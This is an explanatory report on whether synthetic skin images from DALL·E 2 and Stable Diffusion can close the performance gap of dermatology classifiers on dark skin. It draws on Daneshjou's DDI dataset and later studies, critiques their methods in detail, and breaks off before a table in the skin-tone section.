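# Roxana Daneshjou on synthetic skin images as a remedy for missing skin tones in medical AI data

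## The shortage of dark-skin images and the proposal to generate them

Dermatology classifiers are computer models that take an image of skin and output a diagnosis, or a verdict of benign or malignant. Developers train them on collections in which most of the patients have light skin, and several research groups have found that the resulting models do worse on dark skin. One proposed remedy is to have an image generator produce the missing pictures. Roxana Daneshjou, whom Stanford University lists as an assistant professor of biomedical data science and of dermatology, has worked on both the problem and the remedy. She divides her time between treating patients and running a laboratory that tests whether medical AI performs equally well for different groups, according to ConsultantLive's *Does Artificial Intelligence Worsen Health Care Disparities?*

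A classifier learns from labelled examples. For each image, it outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis. Training compares that output with the correct label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, so that the same image would score slightly better next time. After thousands of images, those numbers encode whatever visual patterns appeared with each label, whether or not the patterns belong to the disease. Atopic dermatitis, an itchy inflammatory disease, looks pink on light skin and grey or violet on dark skin, so a model trained almost entirely on light skin has had little chance to learn how it looks on dark skin. Because dark-skin images make up a small share of the total error, training can lower the total error while the model still gets most of them wrong.

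In *Skin cancer detection tools powered by AI are improving*, published by Fast Company Middle East, the computer engineer Mohamed Akrout describes a test in which his group trained a model on photographs of light-skinned patients and then digitally darkened the skin around the lesions. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the condition in each photograph stayed the same. The model had evidently been using the colour of the surrounding skin as a clue.

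### Counting the missing images

Most collections do not record skin tone, which makes the shortage hard to measure. According to Screenshot Media's *New AI skin cancer diagnosis system proved to be less effective*, a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered 21 open-access skin cancer datasets with 106,950 images. Only 2,436 of the images had a recorded skin type. Of those, ten showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin.

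When researchers do record skin tone, they mostly use Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists developed it to classify how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* (2026) notes that it is now often used beyond that purpose, as a stand-in for skin colour and race. Six steps are also too few to capture the range of human skin tones. Judging the type from a photograph adds further error. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) compared hired annotators with a board-certified dermatologist on 312 images. Depending on the type, the annotators matched the dermatologist's choice for 25% to 59% of images and came within one step for 71% to 85%. Most studies group the types in pairs (I–II, III–IV, V–VI), which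 reduces some of this error.

Much of the later work on synthetic images relies on a dataset called Fitzpatrick 17k. Groh and colleagues built it from 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions in two online atlases, DermaAmin and Atlas Dermatologico, and had annotators assign each photograph a Fitzpatrick skin type (FST). The diagnoses came from the atlases and are not known to have been confirmed by biopsy. A dermatologist who checked 504 of the images judged 3.4% wrongly labelled and 69% clearly diagnostic of the stated condition. The dataset has 7,755 images of the lightest skin (types I–II) and 2,168 of the darkest (types V–VI), a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Twenty-five of the 114 conditions have no type VI images, and only seven of the 460 images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, show type VI skin.

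The same team used the dataset to test how such an imbalance affects a classifier. When they trained a model only on types I–II, it named the right condition out of 114 for 15.9% of type III images, 14.2% of type IV, 10.1% of type V and 9.0% of type VI. (Random guessing would give 0.9%.) When they trained only on types V–VI, accuracy was lower on lighter skin, dropping from 12.9% on type IV to 4.4% on type I. Both models did better on skin tones closer to those they were trained on. But when the team trained on a random sample of the whole dataset, which kept the imbalance, accuracy showed no systematic pattern across skin types and was highest on type V. The type V images in the atlases may show conditions that are easier to identify. A raw comparison of accuracy across skin types mixes the effect of skin tone with the effect of which diseases appear in each group.

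### The Stanford study of 2022

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a dataset of 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. No earlier public benchmark contained biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin.

The team began with biopsied patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, and selected the lesions on FST V–VI skin. For each one, they looked for a lesion on FST I–II skin with the same microscopic diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and within ten years of age. Both diagnoses also had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras improve over time. If there was no such match, they accepted a lesion from a similar diagnostic category that met most of the criteria, which preserved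 the ratio of malignant to benign lesions. This produced 208 images of light skin (49 malignant) and 207 of dark skin (48 malignant). The search also yielded 241 images of FST III–IV skin, which were not matched. The FST labels are better than those of Fitzpatrick 17k because they draw on notes from in-person visits and a review by two dermatologists, including Daneshjou.

The team then tested three algorithms that classify lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm, which is available online, was trained on images of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm is a reconstruction of a well-known 2017 Stanford classifier. HAM 10000, named after its training set, was trained on 10,015 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs without access to the biopsy results, and the team combined their votes.

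The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader calls malignant.

| Reader | ROC-AUC, original test | ROC-AUC, all DDI | ROC-AUC, FST I–II | ROC-AUC, FST V–VI | Sensitivity, FST I–II | Sensitivity, FST V–VI |
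|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

All three algorithms did far worse on DDI than on their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light. On dark skin, DeepDerm did no better than chance and ModelDerm missed seven of every eight cancers. HAM 10000 classified nearly every image as benign because the cutoff derived from its developers' data did not carry over to DDI, so its sensitivity is uninformative.

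The sensitivity gaps are statistically significant for ModelDerm and DeepDerm, but they somewhat overstate how much worse the algorithms perform on dark skin. Both algorithms also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin, so they were calling fewer lesions malignant there, whether the lesions were malignant or benign. The gap in ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the cutoff for calling a lesion malignant, is 0.09 to 0.15, with confidence intervals that overlap for each algorithm.

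The dermatologists showed the same pattern. (This report uses the figures in the paper's data table because the sensitivities given in its text, 0.72 and 0.59, don't fit the reported p-value.) They worked from photographs alone, without the examination and history they would have in a clinic, so the result is weak evidence about their everyday practice. But many datasets take their labels from dermatologists looking at photographs, and if those labels are less reliable on dark skin, the few dark-skin images a classifier does get are also less useful for training it. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern in a later and much larger experiment. According to MIT News, dermatologists in that experiment correctly characterised about 38% of images overall and 34% of those showing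 darker skin.

### What real images did to the gap

In the 2022 study, Daneshjou and colleagues improved DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by fine-tuning them, or continuing their training on new images. They could not do this with ModelDerm because they had no access to its internals. They used 60% of DDI for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing, and repeated this with twenty random splits. DeepDerm's ROC-AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin. HAM 10000's rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 on light skin, but by 0.20 to 0.77 on dark skin. After fine-tuning, both models beat the three dermatologists on dark skin.

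Sixty per cent of DDI contains only about 124 images of FST V–VI skin. The team had tried three training methods meant to even out performance between groups using the data DeepDerm already had, and none narrowed the gap. Training on a modest number of real, biopsy-confirmed photographs did narrow it, and synthetic images have to match that result.

The result may not be purely an effect of skin tone. The images for fine-tuning and testing came from the same clinics, so fine-tuning also adapted the models to Stanford's cameras and mix of diseases. The careful matching of light-skin and dark-skin images also failed for the cancers. Common diagnoses account for 42 of the 49 malignancies on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rest are rare conditions, such as cutaneous lymphomas, which were scarce in the algorithms' training data for any skin tone. When the team restricted the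 test to common diseases, ModelDerm's gap vanished (0.68 on light skin, 0.70 on dark), but gaps remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62). Albert Chiou, a senior author, told the Melanoma Research Alliance, for *Improving AI Performance for People of Color*, that the gap held "even when accounting for disease rarity". That is true of two of the three algorithms, but the restricted test included only 16 cancers on dark skin.

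In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier's errors were associated with the category of condition but not with demographic factors. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four newer or retrained models on DDI. The best and worst FST groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class), and the worst group was sometimes the lightest. Unfamiliar diseases had a much larger effect, lowering a cancer-trained model's score from 0.62 to 0.21.

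This mostly doesn't contradict Daneshjou's study. Kunwor and colleagues fitted the final, diagnosing layer of each model on part of DDI before testing on the rest, so their models had already seen labelled dark-skin examples. The 2022 study likewise found no disadvantage for dark skin once its models had trained on DDI, although its remaining differences between light and dark skin were smaller, at 0.02 to 0.03 in ROC-AUC. Kunwor and colleagues also had only 55 to 77 test images per group, too few to establish the direction of any difference. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. Most likely, the collections lack both dark skin and many of the diseases that dark-skinned patients bring to a clinic, and these shortages overlap. Recolouring pictures of common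 diseases would address only the shortage of dark skin.

### How a generator makes a skin image

Collecting real images is slow, and even a deliberate effort to photograph more dark-skinned patients will struggle to reach parity across a hundred or more conditions, some of them rare in everyone. Synthetic augmentation could help fill the gaps by adding generated images to a classifier's real training images. Google researchers produced synthetic skin images in 2019 with a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator, but such images had not been shown to improve classifiers much. Diffusion models revived interest in the approach.

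A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned picture and has the model estimate that noise. The model improves by doing this over a very large number of pictures and noise levels. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, has the model estimate the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats until a picture emerges after some tens of steps. The text prompt is converted into numbers that influence every estimate, so "psoriasis on dark skin" steers the process towards images like the training pictures whose captions resembled those words. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run these steps on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end, which saves a great deal of computing.

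Inpainting applies the same process to part of a picture. The user masks a region of a real photograph, and the model fills only that region, matching it to the prompt and the surrounding pixels. One photograph of a lesion can yield many variants this way. Outpainting keeps the centre of the picture and replaces the border.

Generated images add no clinical observations. A "malignant" label in DDI means that a pathologist examined tissue from a particular person, whereas a synthetic image is labelled with the cancer someone typed into the prompt, and there is no patient whose biopsy could prove the label wrong. The model generates the image from patterns in the pictures it was trained on. If few of them showed a given disease on dark skin, it has to combine what it learned about the disease, mostly on light skin, with what it learned about dark skin. The result will sometimes be accurate,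 but for a disease whose colour changes with skin tone, it may be a convincing image of something no patient has. Akrout compares training on such images to teaching navigation from an inaccurate map.

Recombination can still be useful to a classifier. The large generators have trained on far more pictures than any dermatology dataset holds, and some of what they learned may be missing from the classifier's training set. Even a crude mixture of familiar lesions and unfamiliar skin tones could make the classifier less likely to treat background colour as a symptom, a problem seen in Akrout's darkening test. Testing the classifier on real images that were not used in training would show whether the benefit outweighs the errors.

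Before anyone had run that test with diffusion models, Daneshjou argued for collecting real images rather than generating synthetic ones. She spoke to Nicole Wetsman of *The Verge* in March 2022, the month of the DDI preprint. Wetsman's article, *AI-produced images can't fix diversity issues in dermatology databases*, covered a McMaster University project that turned photographs of light skin into images of dark skin. OpenAI announced its text-guided generator DALL·E 2 the following month, and *Science Advances* published the DDI study in August.

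*Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (Sagers, Groh and colleagues, November 2022) described a pilot experiment with DALL·E 2 and reported gains on small test sets. Its six authors cite the DDI study, but Daneshjou is not among them. She and two others joined all six for a much larger study using Stable Diffusion, *Augmenting Medical Image Classifiers with Synthetic Data from Latent Diffusion Models* (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, August 2023), on which she is listed eighth of nine authors. It drew part of its real data from DDI and found that real images helped considerably more than synthetic ones. Daneshjou shares the 2023 paper's conclusions with eight co-authors, while the objections in the 2022 interview are hers alone.

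## The 2022 pilot with DALL·E 2

Luke Sagers and colleagues wanted to know whether images from DALL·E 2 could improve a classifier's performance on skin tones missing from its training set. They presented their pilot as a poster at a workshop on synthetic data during NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Sagers, James Diao, Pranav Rajpurkar and Arjun Manrai worked at Harvard Medical School, Adewole Adamson at the University of Texas at Austin's Dell Medical School, and Matthew Groh, who had led the work on Fitzpatrick 17k, at the MIT Media Lab. The 2023 study that Daneshjou co-authored builds on their results.

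### From photograph to synthetic image

The team picked seven of the 114 conditions in Fitzpatrick 17k: basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma (another common skin cancer), psoriasis, folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles), prurigo nodularis (hard, itchy lumps), nematode infection (parasitic worms) and neutrophilic dermatoses (inflammatory diseases in which certain white blood cells build up in the skin). They wanted conditions that had many images at the ends of the Fitzpatrick scale and that a classifier could sometimes recognise on skin types absent from its training data. This made the experiment feasible, but it excluded the conditions with no type VI images, where the shortage is worst.

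For each condition, the team drew eight seed images at random from the lightest skin types (FST I–II) and eight from the darkest (V–VI). They cropped each photograph to a square around the diseased area, then used the inpainting tool in DALL·E 2's editor to separate that area and the nearby skin from the background. They gave the edited image to the model with a prompt naming the condition, body part, skin tone and person, for example "An image of psoriasis on the back of a dark-skinned man". Each seed yielded about eight pictures, and the team kept the four that looked most realistic and consistent with the disease. They discarded pictures with distorted anatomy, odd artefacts or disease in the wrong place.

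The dark-skin pictures therefore began as photographs of the same disease on dark skin. The pilot did not test whether a generator can infer how a disease looks on dark skin from pictures of it on light skin, which would be necessary for conditions with no dark-skin images. It is also unclear how much of each original lesion remained in the synthetic versions. If much of it did, the 32 pictures made from eight seed photographs are closer to ordinary edits, such as flipping and relighting, than to new cases.

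Starting from a photograph probably helped with a known weakness of the generator. According to *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the method, DALL·E 2 converts the prompt into a numerical summary of an image, generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels from that summary, and enlarges it in two stages. The summary does not reliably tie each property to its object, so a request for a red cube on a blue cube can come back with the colours mixed up. A skin image likewise has to keep the colour of the lesion apart from the colour of the surrounding skin. (The public version of DALL·E 2 had a modified design, so it may have handled this better.)

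The classifier was VGG16, an image model already trained on everyday photographs. The team followed the training procedure of Groh and colleagues, which adjusts only about 1.1 million of the model's 135 million parameters. It also draws images of rarer conditions more often to correct for imbalance between conditions.

The team trained this classifier on light skin (I–II) alone and tested it on all darker skin, then trained it on dark skin (V–VI) alone and tested it on all lighter skin. For psoriasis, squamous cell carcinoma and neutrophilic dermatoses, they repeated the training after adding the eight real seed images from the end of the scale missing from the training data, and again after adding those seeds plus the 32 synthetic images. They kept the seeds out of the test sets.

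### Separating real gains from synthetic gains

The table gives the percentage of each condition's test images that the classifier identified correctly. The classifier chose from seven possible answers, so random guessing would score about 14%.

| Condition | Trained on | Tested on | Test images | No additions | With 8 real seeds | With seeds and 32 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
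| Neutrophilic dermatoses | I–II | V–VI | 37 | 24.3 | 59.4 | 67.5 |
| Psoriasis | I–II | V–VI | 77 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | I–II | V–VI | 55 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | V–VI | I–II | 177 | 17.5 | 31.0 | 61.0 |
| Psoriasis | V–VI | I–II | 337 | 24.9 | 35.9 | 50.4 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | V–VI | I–II | 272 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 57.7 |

Across the three conditions, the real seed photographs added 25 correct answers on dark skin and the synthetic images added seven, although there were four times as many synthetic images. For neutrophilic dermatoses, in the first row, the classifier got nine of 37 test images right at first, 22 with the eight seeds and 25 with the synthetic images as well. Its accuracy rose by 43 percentage points, 35 from the seeds and eight from the synthetic images. For psoriasis, the seeds added eight correct answers and the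 synthetic images none. For squamous cell carcinoma, each added four.

This division depends partly on the order in which the team added the images. In a separate test, Sagers and colleagues added 2, 8, 16 or 32 synthetic images to the light-skin training set. These runs apparently left out the real seeds, though the team does not specify. Accuracy for neutrophilic dermatoses on dark skin was 29% with two or eight synthetic images, compared with 59% for the seeds alone. It rose to 58% with 16 and 68% with 32. So the full set of synthetic images, without the seeds, did as well as the two together.

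Real photographs still helped more per image than synthetic ones. For neutrophilic dermatoses, eight real photographs helped about as much as 16 synthetic images. For squamous cell carcinoma, eight real photographs gave 62% and 16 synthetic images gave 60%. For psoriasis, it took all 32 synthetic images to match the eight real ones. Because the synthetic images were variations on those same photographs, none of these runs shows what the generator could have contributed without them.

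The paper presents the rising figures as evidence of a dose-response effect, meaning that more synthetic images bring more improvement. That fits the results for the darkest skin types reasonably well. But on types III–IV, the figure for psoriasis rose from 49% to 56% and then fell to 51%, while the figure for squamous cell carcinoma stayed between 43% and 50%.

### Why the reverse direction looks better

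Synthetic images helped most when the classifier was trained on dark skin and tested on light skin. For neutrophilic dermatoses, the seed images raised accuracy by 13.5 points, and the synthetic images raised it by another 30. The synthetic images also added more than the seed images for the other two conditions, and all three gains are too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

The likely reason is the difference in size between the training sets. The seven conditions had 1,284 images of light skin in total and only 347 of dark skin. Neutrophilic dermatoses had 185 light-skin images and 46 dark-skin ones. Adding 40 light-skin images, real and synthetic, to the 46 dark-skin ones made light skin almost half of the training images for that disease, while adding 40 dark-skin images to the 185 light-skin ones made dark skin less than a fifth.

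Part of the benefit may have come from showing the model the missing skin tone more often, rather than from anything new in the generated pictures. The pilot did not compare its results with simply repeating each seed image five times, which would have changed the proportions by the same amount without generating any pictures.

Developers mostly face the opposite problem, too few images of dark skin. The first three rows of the table address this problem, and they show gains from synthetic images of eight, zero and seven points. The pilot did not measure a performance gap between light and dark skin, because it never tested the classifier trained on light skin on other images of light skin. For psoriasis, the expected gap may not have existed. Before the team added synthetic images, the same classifier recognised psoriasis more often on the darkest skin (75%) than on types III–IV (50%).

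### Harm to other diagnoses

Adding synthetic images of one disease changed how well the classifier recognised the others. In the worst case, adding synthetic light-skin images of squamous cell carcinoma to the dark-skin training set lowered accuracy for basal cell carcinoma from 66.4% to 30.7% on types I–II and from 68.1% to 50.5% on types III–IV. Synthetic images of neutrophilic dermatoses also lowered basal cell carcinoma accuracy to 48.5% on types I–II, while those of psoriasis made almost no difference.

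On light skin, the classifier recognised about 73 more squamous cell carcinomas than before and 86 fewer basal cell carcinomas. The two can look alike in a photograph, and the classifier seems to have replaced one error with another. The table above cannot show this because each figure counts how often the classifier caught a disease that was present. A classifier that simply gave that diagnosis more often would also score higher.

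The paper does not report overall accuracy across the seven conditions, but it can be calculated from the figures for each condition in the appendix. Without synthetic images, the classifier trained on light skin correctly identified 53% of images of the darkest skin. This changed to 56% with synthetic images of psoriasis, 57% with neutrophilic dermatoses and 52% with squamous cell carcinoma. When the classifier was trained on dark skin and tested on light skin, accuracy rose from 31% to 38%, 34% and 32% respectively. According to the abstract, synthetic images improve classification "overall and especially for underrepresented groups". For dark skin, that description fits the diseases that received synthetic images much better than it fits all seven combined.

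The design probably made these side effects worse. Each run added the missing skin tone for only one disease, so skin tone became a clue to the disease. Adding images for every condition at once would be more sensible and would remove that clue. It might reduce the harm to the other diagnoses, but it might also shrink the gains.

### Noise, selection and leakage

With 37 test images, the confidence intervals are very wide. The 95% interval for neutrophilic dermatoses on dark skin is 44% to 75% with the seed images and 52% to 83% with the seed and synthetic images together. The combined improvement over the original 24% is clear, but the synthetic images account for only three of the additional photographs classified correctly.

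Those intervals also don't account for the random choices made in training, which cause two classifiers trained on identical images to differ somewhat. The paper reports what appears to be the same baseline twice, with different figures: 75.3% and 79.2% for psoriasis on the same number of dark-skin images, and 24.9% and 19.6% on light skin. Differences of four or five points can evidently arise with no change to the data, which makes gains of seven or eight points from synthetic images hard to trust. For their larger study, Sagers and colleagues averaged five training runs.

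Hand selection adds another uncertainty, because the team discarded about half of the generated pictures and the paper does not report who judged them or how a classifier would have performed with the rejects included. The team recommends testing realism with clinicians. In *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues (2025) later showed six dermatologists and trainees ten DALL·E 2 pictures among other images. The participants recognized the DALL·E 2 pictures as artificial only 42% of the time, but they named the intended disease only 25% of the time, compared with 72% for real photographs. Psoriasis was among the diseases they missed most often. These pictures were generated without a seed photograph, and there was only one per disease, so the pilot's selected images were probably better. Still, someone selecting pictures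 for realism could easily keep some that show the wrong disease.

More seriously, the classifier may have trained on near-copies of its test images. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, confirmed 1,402 pairs of duplicates in Fitzpatrick 17k, including crops, mirror images and second shots of the same patient. The pilot kept seeds out of the test sets, but its paper acknowledges that highly similar images may have remained. If a seed had a duplicate in the test set, the seed and its four synthetic variants would all have helped the classifier recognize that test image. Three such duplicates among the 37 dark-skin images of neutrophilic dermatoses could account for the entire gain from synthetic images in that category. Some duplicates carry different skin-type labels, so the same photograph could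 be in the training set under one skin type and in the test set under another.

Abhishek and colleagues also found that the original Fitzpatrick 17k code used the same images to choose the best version of a classifier and to measure its accuracy, which tends to make the accuracy look higher than it is. The pilot followed that training procedure and describes no separate set of images for choosing the best version.

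Errors in the diagnoses would spread too, since each mislabelled seed produces four mislabelled synthetic images. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, including Groh, estimated that 32% of the labels in Fitzpatrick 17k are wrong, far above the 3.4% from the original spot check. They used medically knowledgeable crowd workers and a review by experts. The workers often disagreed about labels, so the higher figure is debatable. If it is right, eight randomly chosen seeds would include two or three wrong diagnoses on average.

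Test images could also have leaked through DALL·E 2. It was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and if these included the test photographs, which are available online, the synthetic images could have passed some of their details on to the classifier. OpenAI altered the public version to prevent unwanted memorisation, which makes close copies less likely, but Sagers and colleagues could not rule out leakage. OpenAI withdrew DALL·E 2 from its developer interface on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, which makes it harder to repeat the experiment with the same generator.

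## The 2023 study with Stable Diffusion

The team could not tell from the pilot whether DALL·E 2 had helped more than repeating or editing the seed photographs would have. In August 2023, Sagers and colleagues released a much larger study designed to separate the possible sources of improvement. Luke Melas-Kyriazi of Harvard and Oxford and Veronica Rotemberg of the dermatology service at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center joined the team alongside Daneshjou.

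For most of the experiments, the team used the nine most common conditions in Fitzpatrick 17k. Psoriasis had the most pictures (624), and photodermatoses, which are rashes brought on by light, had the fewest (312). The other seven were two cancers (squamous cell and basal cell carcinoma), lichen planus, lupus erythematosus, sarcoidosis, neutrophilic dermatoses and allergic contact dermatitis. After a program called SelfClean had removed likely duplicates, mislabelled pictures and outliers, the nine conditions had 3,699 images in total. The cleaning should have reduced the leakage between training and test images that made the pilot's results hard to interpret, though it may have missed some problem images.

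The team used EfficientNetV2-M, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each of the nine diseases, they set aside 40 images to decide when to stop training and another 40 to measure accuracy, making two sets of 360 images. Because the test set had equal numbers of each disease, a classifier could not raise its overall score just by giving one diagnosis more often, as it could in the pilot. The team added synthetic images for all nine diseases at once, trained every version five times and averaged the results.

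### How the team made 458,920 images

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it removes noise from a compressed version of a picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) train such models to minimise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖², where z_t is the compressed picture at noise level t, ε is the noise in it, y is the text prompt, and ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise. The compression makes very large experiments practical. Rombach and colleagues note that an earlier diffusion model, which worked on full-size pictures, needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor to make 50,000. At that speed, 458,920 pictures would take a month and a half.

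Sagers and colleagues used three methods with the same prompt, "An image of psoriasis, a skin disease", and changed only the name of the disease.

- In text-to-image generation, the model makes the whole picture from the prompt, with no photograph to start from.
- In inpainting, it replaces a central square half as wide and half as high as the photograph. Three quarters of the original picture remains.
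- In in-then-outpainting, it replaces the central square and then the border around it, so that no original pixel is left.

Unlike the pilot's prompts, the study's prompt names no skin tone. With inpainting, the skin tone comes mostly from the surrounding photograph. With text-to-image generation, it depends on what the model associates with the disease, which is probably light skin for most diseases. The study therefore added images in roughly the same mix of skin tones the team already had, and did not try to turn images of a disease on light skin into images of it on dark skin. A later framework, *From Majority to Minority*, names the patient group in the prompt and considers the case where the training images include no one from the minority group.

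Even the pictures with no original pixels stayed close to their sources. The team used CLIP, a model that gives similar pictures similar numbers, to convert each image into 512 numbers, then measured how far apart the images were. Two random real images were 0.242 apart on average, and a real image and a random in-then-outpainted one were 0.241 apart. But an in-then-outpainted image was only 0.084 from the photograph it came from. By this measure, the synthetic images are as varied as the real ones as a group, but each is still a variation on one photograph. CLIP was trained on general pictures, so the distance may reflect the body part and framing more than the lesion.

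For each method, the team generated images with the standard model and with a version fine-tuned using DreamBooth. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced this technique for teaching an image generator about one particular thing, such as somebody's dog, from three to five photographs. The user captions the photographs "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters that means little to the model, and trains the model further on them. Prompts containing that string can then produce images of that dog in new settings.

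After training on so few pictures, the model may start to lose its ability to generate other dogs, and its new pictures may repeat the poses in the photographs. To counter both effects, Ruiz and colleagues first had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs. Training then minimises the error on the photographs plus λ times the error on the generated pictures, with λ set to 1 in their experiments.

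A disease is harder to generate than a dog because the generator has to learn what many patients have in common while still varying the body part, severity and skin tone. If the few photographs used for fine-tuning all show light skin, the model could easily learn light skin as part of the disease. Sagers and colleagues kept the fine-tuning photographs out of the test sets, so the concern here is the variety of the images, not leakage.

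### Large gains from small collections

In the main experiment, the classifier chose among the nine diseases, where random guessing would score 11%. The team trained it on 1, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 228 real images per disease, with or without ten synthetic images for each real one, and with or without image transforms (flipping, cropping, warping and relighting). The transforms are an important comparison because they take almost no computation. If they had produced the same improvement, there would be little reason to run a generator.

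Synthetic images improved accuracy beyond what the transforms achieved. The gains were largest with 16 to 64 real images per disease. With 32 real images per disease and transforms, the best method raised accuracy by 13.2 percentage points, or about 48 more correct answers on the 360 test images, and the result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. With text-to-image generation, accuracy rose for every disease except sarcoidosis, and it rose most for allergic contact dermatitis.

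With 228 real images per disease, adding synthetic images no longer changed accuracy significantly. Again with transforms, the changes were +2.0 points with inpainting (95% interval −1.2 to 5.3), −0.4 with in-then-outpainting (−3.0 to 2.0) and −2.2 with text-to-image generation (−5.5 to 1.1). The method that kept the most of each real photograph did best, which is suggestive, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking.

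In one comparison, adding 320 synthetic images per disease had about the same effect as adding 32 real photographs, a rough ratio of ten to one. The classifier scored 29.4% with 32 real images and 320 in-then-outpainted ones per disease, and 26.3% with 64 real images per disease and no synthetic ones. The difference is not significant (p = 0.39).

That rate deserves some caution. With only 360 test images, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about three points in favour of the real images to ten in favour of the synthetic ones. Both classifiers were also wrong at least 70% of the time, too often to be useful in a clinic. The rate does not hold for larger collections either. When the team had 228 real images per disease and added 2,280 synthetic ones, they could not detect any benefit.

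According to the abstract, the gains from synthetic images are "substantially smaller" than those from real images. This is clearly true per image added, and also for large collections, where only real photographs kept helping. It does not hold for the comparison above, where adding ten times as many synthetic images as real ones did at least as well as doubling the number of real ones. Someone who has 32 photographs of a disease and doesn't expect to get more would have good reason to try an image generator.

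The experiment made the whole disease scarce, on every skin tone, so it does not show that synthetic images would help most when a disease is scarce only on dark skin. Dark-skin images of many diseases are as scarce as the images in the experiment, or scarcer, but a developer with 400 photographs of a disease on light skin and seven on dark skin has a different problem. The classifier has already learned the disease in one form, and the generator has only seven examples of the form it needs to produce. The main text does not break down the nine-way results by skin type, so they offer only indirect evidence about that case.

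### Saturation and the duplication control

The team then tested whether adding more synthetic images would improve accuracy further. Starting from 16, 32 or 64 real images per disease, they added 10, 25, 50 or 75 synthetic images for each real one. They used only text-to-image generation here to limit the computing required. With 16 or 32 real images, adding the first ten synthetic images per real one raised accuracy significantly, by up to 13.3 points. Adding more sometimes helped and sometimes did not, and none of the later changes was significant.

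The team calls this saturation. A likely explanation is that after a few hundred pictures of a disease, the generator mostly repeats combinations that the classifier has already seen, along with any mistakes in how it depicts the disease. Where the benefit levels off is less certain than the abstract's figure of 10:1 implies, because the team tested nothing between zero and ten synthetic images per real one in this experiment. Most of the gain could have come from the first two or three.

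The discussion section describes the result as "monotonic dose-response behavior", meaning that accuracy never falls as the dose rises. According to the results section, however, the effects beyond 10:1 were neither monotonic nor significant. The results section is the better guide because it describes the measurements directly. The experiment supports a jump in accuracy followed by a plateau.

A further experiment compared synthetic images with duplicated photographs, which the pilot had not done. The team took 200 images of each of the nine diseases and cut the number for one disease to 25, 50 or 100. They then added seven, three or one synthetic images per real image, respectively, to bring that disease back to 200. As a control, they filled the same gap with duplicates of the real images. If the duplicates did as well, restoring the balance between diseases would be enough to explain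 the benefit.

The main text describes this experiment only in its methods, and the outcome appears only in a supplementary figure. Neither the results section nor the discussion includes a claim that synthetic images beat duplicates, and the recommendation in the discussion is to use synthetic images alongside "traditional methods of re-weighting and upsampling" (upsampling means showing the classifier the rarer images more often). The experiment also measured accuracy only on the disease whose images had been cut. As in the pilot, a classifier could improve on that measure by giving that diagnosis too often.

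### Accuracy by skin tone

The experiment closest to Daneshjou's own work used DDI, the Stanford collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The team held out 32 images from each of three skin-tone groups as a test set of 96 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the other 560. They then trained classifiers to label lesions benign or malignant, some with ten synthetic images added for each real one and some with none. They generated the synthetic images by inpainting or in-then-outpainting, and tested each method with and without image transforms.

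Sagers and colleagues report that synthetic images raised accuracy in all three groups, and they highlight one gain for each. The table compares those gains with the accuracy of a classifier that labels every lesion benign, calculated from the proportions of benign lesions in the full DDI dataset.

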